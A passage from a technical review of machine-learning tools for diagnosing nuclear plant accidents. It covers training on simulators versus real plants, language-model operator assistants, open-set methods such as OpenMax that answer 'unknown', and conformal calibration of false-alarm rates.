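People who set up a simulation must also choose inputs that the code does not determine, such as the plant's operating history, the speed of its pumps and the thresholds at which its control systems act. In *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, Wood, Montana and colleagues (2024) changed only the first year's average power and the pump speeds of a simulated reactor, and a fault detector's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points.

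Simulated sensor data usually have fewer flaws than real data. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* tests its detector on a real plant fault as well as on data from the PCTRAN simulator, partly because real readings may be noisier. It also allows for sensors that report at different times. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* aims to identify faults despite sensor drift, but its plant data come from PCTRAN, so the drift is simulated too. In a severe accident, readings may be lost altogether. At Fukushima, the crew could read the water level in Unit 1 for only about 20 minutes on the afternoon of the accident, when some battery power briefly returned. A tool that needs a complete set of readings could not have worked while the water level reading was missing.

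Operators change the readings as well. Before the tsunami reached Unit 1, the crew controlled the reactor pressure by repeatedly starting and stopping a cooling system by hand, so it would have risen and fallen several times. The script for NPPAD set an accident and its severity, then let the simulation run. A tool trained on such runs might classify the effects of a crew's actions as signs of a different accident. Developers can add operator actions to a simulation, but they have to decide in advance what the crew will do and when, and a crew unsure of the diagnosis may do something else.

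Faster simulators could supply more training examples. The European project ASSAS set out to speed up ASTEC, a severe-accident code, by replacing parts of it with machine-learning models (Stakhanova and Dressner, 2025, *ASSAS*). More runs would help fill gaps between training examples and could include more combinations of failures. But a diagnosis tool trained on these runs would inherit any errors in ASTEC and any introduced by the machine-learning models.

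Some real transient data are available. *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects*, from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, lists six months of second-by-second readings from a research reactor at Purdue University, which the agency distributes. Purdue prepared the data for testing machine-learning tools, and they include several shutdowns from different power levels. Analysts can use them to test how a tool performs on real sensor readings during a rapid change, although a planned or automatic shutdown of a small research reactor is very different from an accident at a power plant.

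### Tests that train in one setting and test in another

A few studies have measured how tools perform on data from a different source than their training data. One of these, Ifeanyi and Coble's *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, used real plant data from Hope Creek, a boiling-water reactor in New Jersey where debris sometimes clogs the screens on the pumps that supply cooling water to the condenser. The study used ten-day samples of 69 signals from the same season in 2014 and 2018. The 2014 data contained 7 faulty and 23 healthy samples, and the 2018 data contained 4 faulty and 18 healthy ones.

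The study compared three detectors, all trained only on healthy samples. Principal component analysis finds a small number of linear patterns that explain most of the variation in the readings. An autoencoder does something similar with a neural network. Deep centered embedding trains a network to map every healthy sample close to one central point, and treats distance from that point as a sign of a fault. Each detector raised an alarm when its score exceeded the 98th percentile of scores for healthy samples.

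Principal component analysis, the autoencoder and deep centered embedding all did very well when the training and test samples came from the same year. When they were trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data, principal component analysis did worst, and the autoencoder recognised most healthy samples but struggled to detect faulty ones. Deep centered embedding's scores still separated healthy from faulty samples, but the alarm threshold from 2014 no longer fell between the two groups. It classified every sample correctly only after Ifeanyi and Coble adjusted that threshold.

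Having to adjust the threshold is a serious limitation for accident tools, because a plant would have no examples of the new accident to adjust it with. The perfect result also comes from only four faulty samples, and a detector that caught only half of such faults would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Each faulty sample ran from five days before the recorded maintenance to five days after it, so the test does not show whether the detector could have warned staff in time. Still, the study shows that ordinary changes at one plant over four years can cause detectors to fail even if they looked excellent within a single year.

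Lee and colleagues trained an accident-diagnosis tool on one simulator and tested it on another, which represented a different type of plant and stood in for a real plant. The tool uses a prototypical network, which learns to place examples of the same accident close together, represents each accident by a central "prototype," and gives a new case the label of the nearest one. This approach assumes that an accident's symptoms stay much the same from plant to plant even if the exact values differ. For example, a tube rupture should raise radiation levels in the secondary circuit at any pressurized-water reactor. They report that the tool could correctly diagnose accidents on the second simulator. The approach should work less well when other failures or operator actions change the symptoms.

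Wood and colleagues give the clearest measurements of how performance falls as a plant differs more from the training data. They used the RELAP5 system code to simulate three plants and asked a neural network to decide whether each 1,000-second run was normal or contained a small pipe break. The labeled training examples came from the first plant, a 3,600-megawatt reactor that had run at 2,400 megawatts in its first year. The second plant was the same reactor, but with faster pumps and a first year at full power. The third was a 50-megawatt reactor with two coolant loops instead of four.

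They then tried domain adaptation, which trains a network to represent data from two sources in a similar way. Besides the labelled runs from the original plant, the network received normal runs from the new plant, but no accidents. During training, it tried to minimise:

loss = classification error + difference between the plants − shared information

The "difference" is between the distributions of the network's internal features for the two plants. The "shared information" term rewards features that the plants have in common.

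| Network | Original plant | Same plant, different history and pumps | Small plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors processed separately, no adaptation | 93.4% | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Sensors processed separately, with adaptation | – | 91.2% | 81.5% |
| Sensors combined from the start, with adaptation | 94.0% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Sensors combined, with extra layers and memory, with adaptation | 93.2% | 91.3% | 89.6% |

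Without adaptation, the network treated almost every normal run at the small plant as a fault. Adaptation restored most of the lost accuracy using only data from normal operation. This is the most promising result of the three studies, but it depends on accidents changing the readings in roughly the same way at both plants. Wood and colleagues could check this because they had accident simulations for each plant, whereas the owner of a real plant could check only that the normal data matched.

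Even at the original plant, most of the networks missed every break at the outlet of a steam generator, and the best network detected only a few. These breaks were in the second circuit, and most engineers would call them steam line breaks. The team suggests that there may have been too few examples, or that the simulation of the second circuit was too crude. An analyst who entered the overall accuracy of about 90% in a PRA would credit the tool with detecting steam line breaks that it almost never detects.

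All three simulated plants also ran on RELAP5, so the test could not reveal errors in that code. Nobody knows whether two simulated plants differ more or less from each other than a simulation differs from the plant it represents. A 50-megawatt reactor may well differ more from a 3,600-megawatt one than a good simulation differs from its plant. The accuracy figures are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they do not predict how well a tool would work at a real plant.

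### Tests that stay close to the training data

Many published tests use test data from the same conditions as the training data. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* simulated 20 break sizes for each accident at full power and used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. If the data were split by individual record, a test reading could come from the same simulated break as a training reading taken one second earlier. Even if the split kept each run together, the test breaks came from the same simulator, power level and range of sizes as the training breaks.

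Some studies cover more conditions. *A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module* (2024) simulates six faults in an AP1000, a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor, at 50%, 75% and 100% power. It also includes three compound faults, such as a coolant pipe break together with a steam pipe break, but only at full power. Adding compound faults to the training data is an improvement because it gives the tool labels for them. The study doesn't show how the tool would perform on a fourth combination, or on any of the three at half power.

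An AI tool can fail seriously even when it is tested on data from the same distribution as its training data. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained neural networks to control a simulated reactor during load-following, when a plant adjusts its power to match demand. The networks learned to imitate a conventional program that calculates how much boron or water to inject. The balance of power between the top and bottom of the reactor's core had to stay within five percentage points of a target. The team tested each network on 1,000 simulated 48-hour runs, which they say came from the same distribution as the training data.

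The networks still broke the safety limit in 22 to 78 of the 1,000 runs, depending on the design. In one failure, the plant was raising power when it suddenly received a request to reduce it. Networks that imitated the conventional program about equally well differed by up to six percentage points in how often they stayed within the limit. So a low average error did not ensure safe control even under familiar conditions, and these results do not measure how much worse the networks would do under unfamiliar ones.

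The same networks were much safer when Beja-Battais and colleagues used them only to suggest a starting point for the conventional program. Three of the four designs never broke the limit, and the fourth did so in four runs. The calculations also took about 15% less time than with the conventional program alone. The final decision still comes from the conventional program, so a poor suggestion mostly just slows the calculation.

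Developers who can see the test data may also make a test easier without meaning to, by changing a tool until it does well on that particular set. In *CTF4Nuclear*, Price, Riva and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who choose their own test data have an incentive to report optimistic results. They propose a shared benchmark in which an independent referee keeps the test data hidden and publishes the scores. The planned data cover five systems, including a molten salt reactor, a small reactor cooled by heat pipes and a research reactor. Twelve tasks test forecasting and performance with noisy data, limited data and conditions absent from the training data.

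The first results come from simulations of the molten salt reactor. A score of 100 is perfect, and a method that predicted zero for everything would score 0. The table shows six of the methods, with separate scores for interpolation and extrapolation to new conditions.

| Method | Average over 12 tasks | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyKoopman (approximates the system with linear equations) | 71.0 | 43.4 | 42.6 |
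| Assume that nothing changes | 62.7 | 94.0 | 90.7 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 30.0 |
| Moirai-2 (pretrained on many kinds of time series) | 47.2 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| DeepONet (neural network for physical systems) | 36.6 | 28.2 | 5.0 |
| Sundial (pretrained on many kinds of time series) | 27.4 | 95.0 | 91.6 |

Only PyKoopman had a better average than repeating the last observed value. The two ordinary neural networks did much worse at extrapolation than at interpolation. The pretrained models did well at both, but they beat the assumption that nothing changes by less than three points. That assumption works well here because the simulated reactor changes slowly. It would fail badly in the first minutes of a large pipe break, so the high extrapolation scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform in an accident.

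Hidden test data would stop developers from adjusting their tools to the test, but the referee would still have to choose which accidents to include. If the hidden runs came from the same simulator and the same list of accidents, they would share many of the weaknesses of today's tests. A more useful set for PRA would include accidents in which safety systems also fail, the kind NPPAD leaves out. Price and colleagues have built a system that could support such a test, although their current data sets do not cover accidents at large pressurized-water reactors.

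### Language models and other broadly trained models

Language models are trained on far more than one plant's simulated accidents. A model trained on textbooks, operating procedures and accident reports can suggest a moderator dilution even if its training included no simulations of one, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. But the model would also have to recognise the accident from instrument readings, and recent tests provide little evidence on whether it can.

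*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an operator assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant received sensor readings as text and advised on how to bring the testbed from idle to power. It recommended raising the control setting in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses, and it asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous. Asking for information would be valuable in an unfamiliar accident, but the test scenario was a routine procedure. GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, so the test may underestimate what they could do.

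Other work tests knowledge or planning. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) gives models the kind of questions that human operators must answer to get a licence. Passing would show that a model knows a great deal about reactors, but human operators must also demonstrate their skills on a simulator. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) combines language models with event trees to help operators manage new types of incident. This aim is closer to what a PRA would need, but language models also simulate the operators, so the work can't show how a real crew would respond to the advice.

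How well an AI model controls a reactor may depend heavily on specialised training data. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model of 360 million parameters to choose control rod movements for a requested change in power. After training on 1,000 simulated examples, the model came within 1% of the target in 6% of test runs, compared with 92% after training on 100,000. When the team skipped a stage of training on valid rod commands, the model almost never succeeded, so its original training on general text was of little use by itself.

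Every test run began with the control rods in the same positions and the rest of the reactor in its normal state. Lee, Roy and colleagues say their results do not address abnormal operation or faulty sensors, and they present the model as one part of a system with other safeguards. The results suggest that training on more simulated data can make a model very reliable within the conditions those data cover, but they do not show whether the same training would help in an accident outside those conditions.

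Researchers have also pretrained models on large collections of numerical time series, hoping they will work on new systems without further training. The results so far are mixed. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports average errors of about 8% to 14% when such models forecast solar power, wind power and electricity demand, and describes these errors as far too high for running a grid. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that a pretrained model's forecasting errors peaked at the boundaries of an anomaly, and concludes that such a model is better suited to detecting when something changes. During a nuclear accident, alarms and the automatic shutdown would usually mark that moment already, and the crew would need to know what had changed.

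Broader training could still make a tool less likely to fail in a rare sequence. For example, a language model might suggest a combination of two accidents when no single familiar one explains all the readings. But broader training also makes it harder to measure the mismatch between the training data and the accidents being assessed. The developers of an ordinary classifier can list every simulated run in its training data, and an analyst can compare that list with the sequences in a PRA. Plant staff could not make this comparison for a large language model. Testing one on a famous accident such as Three Mile Island might only show that it had memorized the published reports.

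A better test would use a simulator to combine failures in ways that no public document describes, at a plant whose design differs from the published ones. Researchers would give the model the readings a crew would have, with some missing or faulty, and report how often it was wrong in each accident sequence. They would also need to repeat the test with small changes to the readings, since a model that gives the right diagnosis once may not do so every time.

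## Diagnosis tools that can report an unknown accident

A language model can reply that no familiar accident fits the readings, but an ordinary accident classifier can't, because its last step divides 100% probability among the accidents in its training data. Researchers have therefore built classifiers that can also answer "unknown" or "don't know," an approach called open-set recognition. Such a classifier can raise a false alarm by rejecting a type of accident it was trained on, which an ordinary classifier can't do. It can also still make a missed detection by classifying an unknown accident as a known one.

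### Why an ordinary classifier always names a known accident

The last layer of a classifier gives each known accident type a score, also called an activation. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of type k = exp(score of type k) ÷ Σ exp(score of each known type)

Suppose a network is trained to recognize only loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs), tube ruptures and steam line breaks, and the plant has a moderator dilution. The network still has to produce three scores, which might be 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities the crew would see: 84.4% for a LOCA, 11.4% for a tube rupture and 4.2% for a steam line break.

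These percentages depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −4, −6 and −7, each seven points lower, would produce the same percentages. Low scores for every known accident might have been a useful warning, but softmax removes that information before the crew see the output.

Developers could make the tool reject any diagnosis with a probability below, say, 90%. That would work in this example, but an unfamiliar accident can produce larger differences between the scores. Doubling the scores to 6, 2 and 0 raises the probability of a LOCA to 98.0%, and multiplying the original scores by five raises it to 99.995%.

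Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network behaves this way. Its units, called ReLUs, pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for each class is a linear function of the input. Far enough from the training data in any direction, the inputs stay in one region. In almost every direction, the differences between scores then keep growing with distance, and the probability of one class approaches 100%.

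The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas plant instruments have limited ranges, so it doesn't show what a particular tool will do in a particular accident. But it does mean developers can't assume that a probability threshold will catch very unusual readings. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial remedy, which is to add an extra class that gets the highest probability far from the training data. This would not help with an unknown accident whose readings are close to those of a known one.

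### "Don't know" answers since the 1990s

As early as 1994, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig argued in *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ* that a classifier should output "don't know" when a transient is unlike those in its training data, and so needs a measure of how close new readings are to that data. The most popular networks of the time had no such measure.

A year later, Bartal and colleagues demonstrated a tool that could report an unknown accident, using simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1, a pressurized-water reactor in California. Their probabilistic neural network places a small bell-shaped curve around each training example. To classify new readings, it adds up the heights of the curves at that point for each accident type. If the readings are far from all the examples, every total is close to zero and the tool can return "don't know." Hein and colleagues later proved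 that radial basis function networks, which also use closeness to the training examples, give every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from the data. With three classes, each would get about 33%.

The developers of such a tool still have to decide how closely an event must match a known accident for the tool to identify it as that accident. Embrechts and Benedek (2004), in *Hybrid identification of nuclear power plant transients with artificial neural networks*, described "don't know" transients as especially challenging to identify correctly.

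Yang and Kim used one network to diagnose the accident and a separate autoencoder to check whether the training data covered it. The tool reports an "untrained event" when the autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds the largest error from training. In the test with the withheld steam line break, the error passed this threshold only in the later part of the run. Until then, the crew would have seen a changing diagnosis and no message that the accident was unfamiliar. Because the threshold is the largest training error, one odd training example could raise it enough to hide many unknown accidents. *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* (2020) extended the combination of a diagnosis network and an autoencoder to a plant that is raising its power.

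Dos Santos (2023), in *System Based on Convolutional, Recurrent and Autoencoder Neural Networks*, reported that a tool correctly gave a "don't know" response in 100% of cases and identified 99.82% of known events. A "don't know" score depends on which events the researcher chose as unknowns. An event that looks nothing like the known accidents is easy to reject, but the next unknown accident may resemble them more closely.

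### How OpenMax works

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, introduced OpenMax, a method for image recognition that researchers have since applied to nuclear accidents. It replaces softmax in a network that developers have already trained, so they don't have to train the network again. Kim and colleagues prepared their accident classifiers in four steps:

1. They ran the training examples through the network and kept those that it classified correctly.
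2. For each accident type, they averaged the scores of its examples. The result is the type's mean activation vector.
3. They measured how far each example's scores were from the mean for its type. Their measure combined straight-line distance with the angle between the two sets of scores.
4. They fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for extreme values, to the largest distances for each type. A setting called η (eta) determines how many distances count as "largest."

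When new readings arrive, the tool measures the distance d between their scores and the mean for each known type. From the fitted curve, with scale λ and shape k, it then calculates:

ω = 1 − exp(−(d ÷ λ)ᵏ)

ω is near 0 when the new scores are typical of that accident type and near 1 when they are unusually far from it. The tool multiplies each original score by 1 − ω. It adds up the amounts removed to form a score for a new "untrained" class, then applies softmax to all the scores, including the new one.

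In an invented example, the mean scores for a LOCA are 8, 1 and 0, λ is 2 and k is 3. The table compares a real LOCA with the moderator dilution from earlier, using only straight-line distance. Both accidents are far from the mean scores for tube ruptures and steam line breaks, so ω is 1 for those two types.

| | Real LOCA | Moderator dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 7, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
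| Softmax probability of a LOCA | 99.7% | 84.4% |
| Distance from the LOCA mean | 1 | 5 |
| ω for a LOCA | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Revised scores | 6.18, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Score for "untrained" | 1.82 | 4 |
| OpenMax probability of a LOCA | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenMax probability of "untrained" | 1.3% | 94.8% |

The tool accepts the LOCA and rejects the dilution. The 94.8% comes from comparing the new scores only with those of known accidents. The calculation uses no information about what unknown accidents look like or how often they happen, so 94.8% isn't really the probability that the accident is unknown, and an analyst couldn't use it as a probability in a PRA.

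OpenMax can also miss an unknown class that resembles a known one. Bendale and Boult give the example of an unfamiliar type of shark, whose scores may be too similar to those of a known shark for OpenMax to reject it. A nuclear tool trained to recognize steam line breaks might similarly miss a feedwater line break, because both accidents drain a steam generator. Bendale and Boult therefore recommend also rejecting any input for which no class is probable enough.

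That second check also matters when new readings are far from every known accident. In that case ω is 1 for all the known accidents and the "untrained" score is the sum of the original scores, so "untrained" ranks first only if that sum is positive. With scores of −4, −6 and −7, the sum is −17, and the tool would give each known accident 33% and "untrained" almost nothing. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the sum positive, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

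### Withholding one accident at a time

Kim and colleagues tested OpenMax on nine networks, each trained with one accident type withheld. For each withheld accident, they built three networks that differed only in their activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input before passing it on. Of the three standard functions they used, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, ELU curves them smoothly towards a fixed negative value, and tanh squeezes all values into the range from −1 to 1. The table shows how often each network recognised the withheld accident as one it had not been trained on.

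| Withheld accident | ELU | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam line break | 99.06% | 89.38% | 37.77% |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LOCA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Seven of the nine networks detected the withheld accident more than 99% of the time, whereas an ordinary classifier would get every withheld accident wrong. False alarms lowered accuracy on any known accident type by at most 1.43 percentage points.

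The steam line break results are much less reassuring. The probability of a missed detection was 0.94% with ELU and 62% with ReLU, a choice many developers would consider minor. An ordinary test would not have revealed this difference, because all nine networks had scored 100% on the known accidents before the team added OpenMax. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites evidence that image classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes tend to be better at detecting unknown ones, but that can't help a developer choose between networks that all have perfect scores.

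Kim and colleagues say further work is needed to explain the difference. The proof about ReLU networks does not fully explain it, because the ReLU networks detected every withheld LOCA and tube rupture. Negative sums of scores are another possible cause. The team could check this by examining the original scores for the breaks that the network missed.

The test was also smaller than its 1,116 steam line break examples suggest. They came from 36 simulated breaks, covering six sizes, three coolant loops and locations inside and outside the containment building. The team cut each run into 31 five-minute windows, starting ten seconds apart. Neighbouring examples are therefore almost identical, and the high detection rates are much weaker evidence than the same rates on 1,116 separate accidents would be.

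The first window also started five minutes after the reactor trip, so the tool could not give an answer until five minutes later. By then the crew would already be following a procedure based on their own diagnosis. Yang and Kim's tool needed time to recognise a steam line break as unknown, so detection in the first few minutes may be harder than these results suggest.

### Tuning a tool with the unknown accident in view

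When the setting η is small, the Weibull curve describes only the most distant training examples, so a new case has to be very far from the mean to look unusual. Raising η includes examples closer to the mean, and moderate distances begin to look unusual too. The tool then detects more unknown accidents but also rejects more known ones.

Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) tried values of η from 10 to 300 in *Detection of Untrained Class for Accident Diagnosis Model*, an earlier account of the ELU experiments. For each withheld accident, they reported the value with the highest average accuracy over the known and withheld types. That value was 50 for the steam line break, 30 for the tube rupture and 120 for the LOCA.

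To find those values, the team had to know how the tool performed on the supposedly unknown accident. The reported detection rates are therefore the best that OpenMax could achieve with ideal tuning. Developers of a real tool would have to choose one value of η before an unknown accident happened, and a value that suited one accident might be too low for another. The team recognises that no data on real unknown accidents would exist, and suggests that developers withhold known accidents in turn and use the results to choose a reasonable value, even if it isn't the best one.

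That procedure could still fail. Suppose developers had withheld only tube ruptures and LOCAs when choosing between ELU, tanh and ReLU. All three would have detected every withheld accident, so the developers might well have chosen ReLU. If the unknown accident had then been a steam line break, the tool could have missed most examples of it, even with the best value of η.

A fairer test would withhold at least two accident types, using one to tune the tool and the other to measure its performance. With only three types, this would leave the classifier one to learn, so it would have nothing to distinguish. NPPAD's 17 types would allow many combinations. The spread of the results would also be informative, because a tool that detects 99% of cases of one unknown accident and 38% of another has no single detection rate that an analyst can apply to the next one.

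### Prototypes and compound faults

OpenMax measures distances between scores that the network learned for classifying known accidents rather than detecting unknown ones. Correct classification only requires each known accident to be on the right side of a boundary. Examples of the same type can therefore be widely scattered, which leaves plenty of room for an unknown accident to fall among them.

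Prototype learning reduces this problem by training the network to group each accident type tightly around its prototype, with empty space between types. Lee and colleagues used it to transfer diagnoses between plants. Their tool always chose the nearest prototype, but a tool can instead report the accident as unknown when even the nearest prototype is too far away.

In 2024, Li and colleagues built such a tool for nuclear plant faults by combining prototypes with a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in its input. *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool separated known faults more clearly than an ordinary convolutional network and detected unknown ones better.

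However, unknown accidents won't necessarily land in the empty space. The network learns which features distinguish the known accidents and may ignore others. For example, if the boron concentration doesn't help tell a LOCA from a tube rupture, the network could ignore it and place a moderator dilution inside one of the known clusters. A single prototype may also poorly summarize an accident that looks different at different power levels, since the average could fall between two clusters, where there are no examples. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) addresses this by using several smaller clusters for each class.

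Compound faults are a natural test for these methods, because a combination of two known faults may land between their prototypes. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses composite faults in bearings as the unknown class. Its tool rejects a case if either of two conditions holds:

- The distance to the nearest prototype is more than 0.3 times the distance to the second nearest.
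- The distance to the nearest prototype is more than three times the typical spread of that class.

A known fault at a distance of 1 from its own prototype and 10 from the next has a ratio of 0.1, so it passes the first check. A composite fault at distances of 4 and 5 has a ratio of 0.8, so the tool rejects it even if the nearest class is spread widely enough for the fault to pass the second check. But one fault can hide another. A large steam line break might change the readings so much that a small simultaneous tube rupture barely affects them, and the combination would be close to the steam line break prototype.

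The reactor coolant pump study is a fairer test than the accident experiments in one important way, because Kim, Oh and colleagues used different unknown faults for tuning and for the final test. Their tool diagnoses faults from the vibration of a rotating shaft. It turns the vibration into orbit plots, which trace the shaft's path, and recurrence plots, which show when the vibration returns to an earlier state. For each known condition, a separate autoencoder learns to reconstruct the features of these images. The tool then computes a score that rises with higher reconstruction error and lower classification probability, and it reports "unknown" if the score exceeds a threshold.

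One data set came from a simulated rotor and the other from a laboratory test rig. The table shows accuracy on the final test, which included known and unknown conditions. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Method | Simulation, orbit plots only | Simulation, both plots | Test rig, orbit plots only | Test rig, both plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a threshold | 76.6% | 76.1% | 86.4% | 79.9% |
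| OpenMax | 67.8% | 91.6% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Separate autoencoders | 85.6% | 99.7% | 97.1% | 99.0% |

The separate autoencoders did best in every column. OpenMax was worse than a simple softmax threshold in the first column but much better in the second, so its performance depended heavily on how the team presented the data to the network.

Overall accuracy can also hide a complete failure to detect unknown faults. On the test rig's tuning data, which contained three known conditions and one unknown fault, the softmax threshold scored 75.0% in every training run. If the four conditions had equal numbers of examples, a tool that classified every known example correctly and missed every unknown one would also score 75%.

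The unknown faults in the simulation were not entirely new, either. One of the faults used for tuning was oil whirl, an instability in the oil film that supports the shaft. Two of the three unknown faults in the final test combined oil whirl with different amounts of unbalance, and unbalance was also among the known conditions. The study therefore shows that the tool could detect new combinations of partly familiar faults, which is useful, but not how it would handle a completely different fault. It also includes no data from a working nuclear plant.

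For a PRA, the most important combinations may be a familiar accident with additional equipment failures, such as a tube rupture in which a safety pump fails to start. A tool that labels this a tube rupture is correct, so a standard test would count a rejection as a false alarm. But the crew might need to act differently because of the failed pump, and a confident, familiar label could make them slower to notice it. A rejection could help them if they had another good way to diagnose the accident, or delay them if they didn't. To measure how often the tool gives each response, researchers could simulate the same tube rupture with and without the pump failure and report the tool's answers separately for each sequence.

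## What a guaranteed false-alarm rate does and does not cover

The tools described so far reject an accident when a score passes a threshold, which their developers chose by rule of thumb or by checking how well it caught the supposedly unknown accident. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only held-out runs of known accidents, with a proof that the false-alarm rate will stay below a limit the developers choose. The proof does not cover missed detections, which a PRA would rely on the tool to avoid.

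### How conformal calibration works

Developers set aside m runs of known accidents that they did not use for training. They give each run a score that is higher when the run looks less familiar, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If α (alpha) is the chosen limit on false alarms, the threshold is the score at rank k:

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The tool then rejects any new run that scores above the threshold.

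Suppose nine calibration runs score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15, and the limit is 20%. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.11. The tool would accept a run scoring 0.09 and reject one scoring 0.13.

If the new run is a known accident from the same source as the nine calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The tool rejects it only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. This argument works for any network and any score, however bad, and requires only exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with a calibration run would not change their joint probability.

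With a limit of 5%, the same nine runs would give k = 10, and there is no tenth score. The threshold is then infinite and the tool accepts everything. To get a usable threshold, k must be no larger than m, which means:

m ≥ 1/α − 1

A limit of 5% therefore needs at least 19 runs, 1% needs 99, and 0.1% needs 999.

The limit also holds only on average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average guarantee does little for someone with a single, unlucky set. With 142 runs and a 5% limit, there is a 43% chance that the tool's true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and a 5% chance that it is above about 8%. If many plants used the same tool with the same calibration runs, an unlucky set would affect all of them.

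More runs would narrow this spread, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 are enough for most purposes. For small sets, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee that applies to the individual tool in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, and Bates and colleagues offer a similar one. In the example with 142 runs, moving the threshold from the 136th score to the 140th would give at least 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%. Requiring that confidence raises the minimum number of runs from 19 to 59.

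### The SCOPE study

Ahmad Aseeri applied conformal calibration to the NPPAD simulations in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, published in June 2026. The tool, SCOPE, looks at windows of 30 readings taken ten seconds apart. A convolutional network called the encoder turns each window into 32 numbers, which give a point on the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions. Training moves windows from the same accident family closer together on the sphere and windows from different families further apart. SCOPE then scores a new window by its distance from the training windows:

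score = (1 − cosine similarity to the fifth-nearest training window) ÷ 2

Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical points and −1 for two on opposite sides of the sphere, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A run's score is the highest score of any of its windows, so one strange window is enough to reject the run, and SCOPE does not reverse a rejection later.

Using one score per run avoids treating overlapping windows as separate evidence. SCOPE had about 130,000 training windows but only 142 calibration runs, and the proof applies to the runs.

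Aseeri split the runs from SCOPE's four known families (LOCAs, tube ruptures, steam line breaks and feedwater line breaks) into 50% for training, 10% for choosing settings, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The test also included 488 runs from other categories, 482 of them from five families with at least 82 runs each. The results below are averages over five random seeds, and the detection rates cover those five families.

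Aseeri also divided each limit by a safety margin, in case the runs were not quite exchangeable. To estimate the margin, SCOPE sets a threshold on one half of the calibration runs, counts the false alarms in the other half, then swaps the halves and repeats.

| Chosen limit | Limit used | False alarms | Unknown runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, with margin | 6.6% | 6.2% | 82.8% |
| 5%, with margin | 3.3% | 3.8% | 80.9% |
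| 5%, no margin | 5% | 5.0% | 82.8% |
| 1%, no margin | 1% | 1.0% | 63.3% |
| 1%, with margin | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

False alarms stayed at or below the chosen limit in every row. SCOPE also separated known from unknown runs better than the alternatives. Its AUROC, the probability that a random unknown run scores higher than a random known one, was 0.884, compared with 0.820 for the best alternative and 0.758 for OpenMax on the same encoder.

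In the last row, the tool met the strictest limit by never rejecting anything. The article gives two values for the safety margin, 2.22 in its description of the method and 1.52 in its results. For a 1% limit, the first would require about 222 calibration runs and the second about 151, so 142 was too few for either. Without the margin, 142 runs are enough, but the threshold is then the highest calibration score. A single unusual run could raise it substantially, which may be why the detection rate varied so much between seeds (standard deviation 18 percentage points).

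The article also gives two different times for SCOPE to detect an unknown accident. The results section reports a median of about 290 seconds, the time spanned by 30 readings, so SCOPE rejected most of these runs as soon as it had a full window. The discussion section gives 7 to 12 minutes, perhaps from an earlier version of the scoring rule. In either case, SCOPE, like the OpenMax tool, would produce a result too late to help a crew choose its first procedure.

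### The same limit with very different detection rates

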